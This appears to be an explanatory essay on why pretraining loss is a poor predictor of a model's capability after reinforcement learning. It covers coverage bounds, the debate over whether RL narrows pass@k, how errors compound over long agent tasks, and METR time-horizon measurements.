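Suppose that ten problems each have one right answer, and that two models have the same average loss on those answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.37 on all ten problems | 1 on nine problems, 0.000045 on the tenth |
| Average loss per answer | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| pass@1 | 37% | 90% |
| pass@16 | Over 99% | 90% |

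Model A has a loss of 1 nat on each of ten problems. Model B has a loss of 0 on nine of them and 10 nats on the last, so its average loss is also 1 nat. Model B is much better for a user who wants one answer, but a developer about to start reinforcement learning might prefer model A. If the developer samples answers in groups of eight, model A would produce at least one right answer to any given problem 97% of the time. Model B would solve its tenth problem in only about one group out of 2,750, so its score would probably stay at 90% while model A's could approach 100%.

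Neither the loss nor the pass@1 score of a base model is therefore enough to predict how good it will be after reinforcement learning.

### From divergence to coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out how much a low loss guarantees about coverage. They compare the model's probabilities, π̂, with those of the source of the training data, π_D, and assume that this source contains good answers reasonably often. For a prompt x and a response y, the ratio π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) is the number of times too rare the model makes the response. Their coverage profile is the share of responses from the source that the model makes at least N times too rare:

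Cov_N = P[π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

This measure counts misses, so a lower value means better coverage. If the source always gives the right answer to the ten problems, model A gives every right answer a probability 2.7 times lower than the source does, and model B gives the last one a probability 22,000 times lower. Cov₁₆ is then 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that comes from the model's errors, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. An average limits how often a quantity can be very large, which gives the bound

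Cov_N ≤ divergence/(ln N − 1 + 1/N)

Both models in the example have a divergence of 1 nat, so the bound guarantees only that Cov₁₆ is at most 54%. At this divergence, guaranteeing that a model misses no more than 10% of responses would require about 60,000 samples per problem.

Longer answers weaken the guarantee further, because the loss is usually reported per token while the divergence in the bound adds up over the whole response. Suppose a model's divergence is 0.02 nats per token. Over a 20-token answer, this totals 0.4 nats, and Cov₂₅₆ is at most 9%. Over a 1,000-token solution, it totals 20 nats, and the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits Cov₂₅₆.

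Actual coverage can be much better than the bound. A model may give zero probability to a one-in-a-thousand response that it has never seen. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only one response in a thousand. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but coverage stayed the same. A few of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn, and these added to the divergence without affecting coverage on the rest.

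They also prove that a model that fits its training data as well as possible tends to have good coverage, with a guarantee that does not directly weaken as responses get longer. Giving a training response 1/N of its true probability adds ln N nats to the model's loss relative to the true distribution, so a model that does this for many responses cannot be the best fit. The main proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit.

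Training may not find a model with good coverage in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, plain stochastic gradient descent can give worse coverage as responses get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes the problem. They suggest that Adam may help similarly because it also rescales gradients. If this is right, changing the optimizer could change coverage by more or less than it changes the loss, but they did not test this on language models.

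### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

In another of their experiments, the two measures directly conflicted. Each graph had a start, a target and eight layers of four points in between. Two of the layers had two usable points, one even and one odd, which left four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the correct path followed one rule about even and odd points, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but doing so required a calculation that the model could not learn in the time available.

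Chen and colleagues first trained a six-layer transformer on an equal mixture of these two kinds and a third kind, in which any valid path was acceptable. They then continued training on the 90/10 mixture, and the divergence from the training data kept falling. Coverage improved at first. As the model lost the rarer rule, coverage got worse, and the chance that at least one of many samples contained the correct path fell too.

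A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two models can generate both candidate paths but can't determine which rule applies. The first gives each path a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats per path. The second gives the common path 0.9 and the rare one 0.1, which lowers its loss to 0.33 nats. The second model is better with one attempt, but with eight attempts it finds the correct path only 95.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the first, because it fails on 43% of the graphs where the rare path is correct.

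The developer of such a model should not choose a checkpoint by loss alone. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares every pair of checkpoints on held-out responses. In each pairing, a checkpoint's count is the number of responses to which it gives at most 1/N of the probability the other checkpoint gives. The tournament selects the checkpoint whose highest count across all pairings is smallest. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than the divergence did.

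This experiment is small and artificial, built so that the model could not fit all the data. It shows that lower loss can bring worse coverage, but not how often this happens in pretraining. The measure is also stricter than many tasks need, because it counts whole responses. A mathematics problem may have many acceptable solutions, so a model can miss some of them and still reach the right answer.

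### Whether reinforcement learning narrows coverage

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or only makes existing successes more reliable. If it only improves reliability, the finished model is limited by the base model's coverage, meaning the range of problems the base model can solve at least some of the time. That coverage matters less if reinforcement learning can also create new abilities.

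*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative science questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

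Lucky guesses could explain a high pass@k score in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the same pattern in programming, because a program must pass a set of tests. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised scores at every number of attempts.

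An average score can hide gains on some problems and losses on others, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked individual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. After unusually long reinforcement learning, ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. In one comparison of 14-billion-parameter models, there were 16 gains and 23 losses, a difference that could easily be chance.

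They also found that the benefit can be large even when coverage stays the same. On one set of graph-colouring problems, the first version of ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, yet both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. The trained model is far more useful in practice, even though both models have the same pass@2,048.

Rewarding right answers need not narrow the range of answers a model gives. Zhou notes that exact optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the base model would raise the probability of every right answer the base model had some chance of giving. In practice, training samples only a few answers per problem. If a rare right answer is not among them, that problem does nothing to preserve it, while training on easier problems makes the model more likely to use its usual approach. The right answer can become too rare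 to find before training rewards it.

### Evidence that it can widen coverage

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training teaches new abilities but destroys more old ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. Between the 5th and the 20th pass over the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

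The base model may still be able to solve a problem it failed 256 times, since a correct answer with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from 256 samples 77% of the time. A second experiment is less open to this objection. When the researchers updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1 regardless of the group's average, so the model could still learn from these problems by making its usual mistakes less likely.

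They then built a method that puts most of the training effort into these problems. It raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks and kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level. On three benchmarks, pass@256 improved by at most 0.4 points. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. These results are better evidence that training can preserve coverage than that it can greatly widen it.

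Larger gains have come from tasks on which the starting model was very weak. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes an image-reading model trained to solve mazes. The original model found no solution in 512 attempts for mazes needing at least two turns, while the trained model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability probably comes from the teacher, as in distillation.

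*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. As with exact-match scoring, the chance of a fully correct solution shrinks exponentially with its length. Practice on solvable problems makes each step more reliable, which lets the model solve longer problems. On a hypothetical 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time would have a pass@256 of 0.02%. With 80% accuracy per step, its pass@256 would be 95%, even if it had never solved a 20-step problem in training.

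The evidence is mixed on whether longer training widens coverage. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training can widen it. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost coverage as training went on, and Wu and colleagues found gains on two benchmarks that later turned into losses. The length of training probably matters less than which problems the model trains on and whether it solves any of them.

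Current evidence suggests that common forms of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model's coverage, though better-chosen problems or outside help can extend that coverage. A method that reaches the same loss with less pretraining compute could therefore produce a worse reasoning model if it reduces coverage. In Nakamura and colleagues' very sparse models, for example, most of the decline in arithmetic remained after reinforcement learning.

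### How errors compound on long tasks

The exact-match formula also describes an agent that must get every step right and never corrects an error. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to s is

H = ln s/ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
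| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Halving the per-step error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Benchmarks of short tasks can easily miss such a difference. On 1,000 single-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy would make about 10 mistakes and one with 99.5% about 5, a gap that could be due to chance. Two models that appear equal in loss and benchmark scores could therefore differ twofold in the length of task they can complete.

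Some efficiency gains do not produce large gains on long tasks, even though improvements per step compound. Suppose that errors per step fall with compute at the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected Hoffmann formula. A threefold efficiency gain would then cut errors by 18%. For a model with 99% accuracy per step, the task length it can complete half the time would rise from 69 steps to 84. Doubling that length would take about 47 times the compute. The exponent describes loss, and agents' errors may fall faster or slower than that.

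### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make independent errors at a constant rate. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires almost no outside knowledge or planning, so failures on later turns mostly reflect trouble carrying out a known plan.

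The study compared Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models kept the running total correct for more turns. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If errors were independent and equally likely on every turn, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

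To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct answers, but they also got worse when the earlier answers contained mistakes.

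A model trained to continue text may treat its own errors as a pattern to follow, and getting better at continuing patterns could even make this worse. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the problem directly, because the model predicts each token from real text rather than from its own earlier output. So two models with the same loss might differ as agents.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another possible cause is the absence of their earlier reasoning from the context, which makes them work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

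Written reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it, while the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences between commercial models cannot be attributed to pretraining alone, because their developers also trained them differently after pretraining.

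### Errors that an agent can repair

The running-total test counts a run as failed after one mistake, but many real tasks are more forgiving. A programmer can run the tests, read the error message and fix the code. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors before they do lasting harm, the length it can complete with even odds is approximately

H ≈ 0.69/(e × (1 − c))

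An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs half its errors, it can complete about 138 steps at the same success rate, as many as an agent with half the error rate that repairs none. If it repairs 90%, it can complete nearly 700. Noticing and fixing mistakes can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in accuracy per step.

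Repairs take extra steps, and some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. Sinha and colleagues also point out that real tasks may have several correct plans and steps of very different difficulty. They still found that earlier errors led to more errors in three more realistic tests, which involved a simulated household, online shopping and general questions that require tools. The simple formula pᵗ overestimates the chance of success when one error leads to another and underestimates it when the agent can recover. Only tests on long tasks can show which effect is stronger for a given model.

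### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and measured time horizons

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a model that answers without reasoning at length first, but used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to reason. The most likely explanation is that this training, which follows pretraining, improved capability more than GPT-4.5's extra compute did.

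OpenAI has not published the losses of the two models, so the contrast does not show that a model with a higher loss became the better agent. GPT-5 may also have had better data or a more efficient design. But a forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The best-known measure of long-task ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the task length at which a model completes half of the tasks, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019.

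These figures are very uncertain. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for unsupervised work. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a horizon of 214 minutes would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

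The rise in time horizons reflects larger training runs, better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning and better tools for agents, so it does not isolate the effect of efficiency gains in pretraining loss. The controlled comparisons by Du, Tian, Waleffe, Saunshi and their colleagues did not test agents on long tasks. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a threefold efficiency gain in pretraining loss lengthens the tasks an agent can complete as much as three times the compute would.

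A controlled test would start with two base models that have the same loss on the same text but were pretrained with different methods. Researchers would give both the same reinforcement learning and the same tools, then compare how long a task each could complete and how often it recovered from errors. Starting with the running-total task would take little compute, because models with only a few billion parameters can already do its individual steps well.
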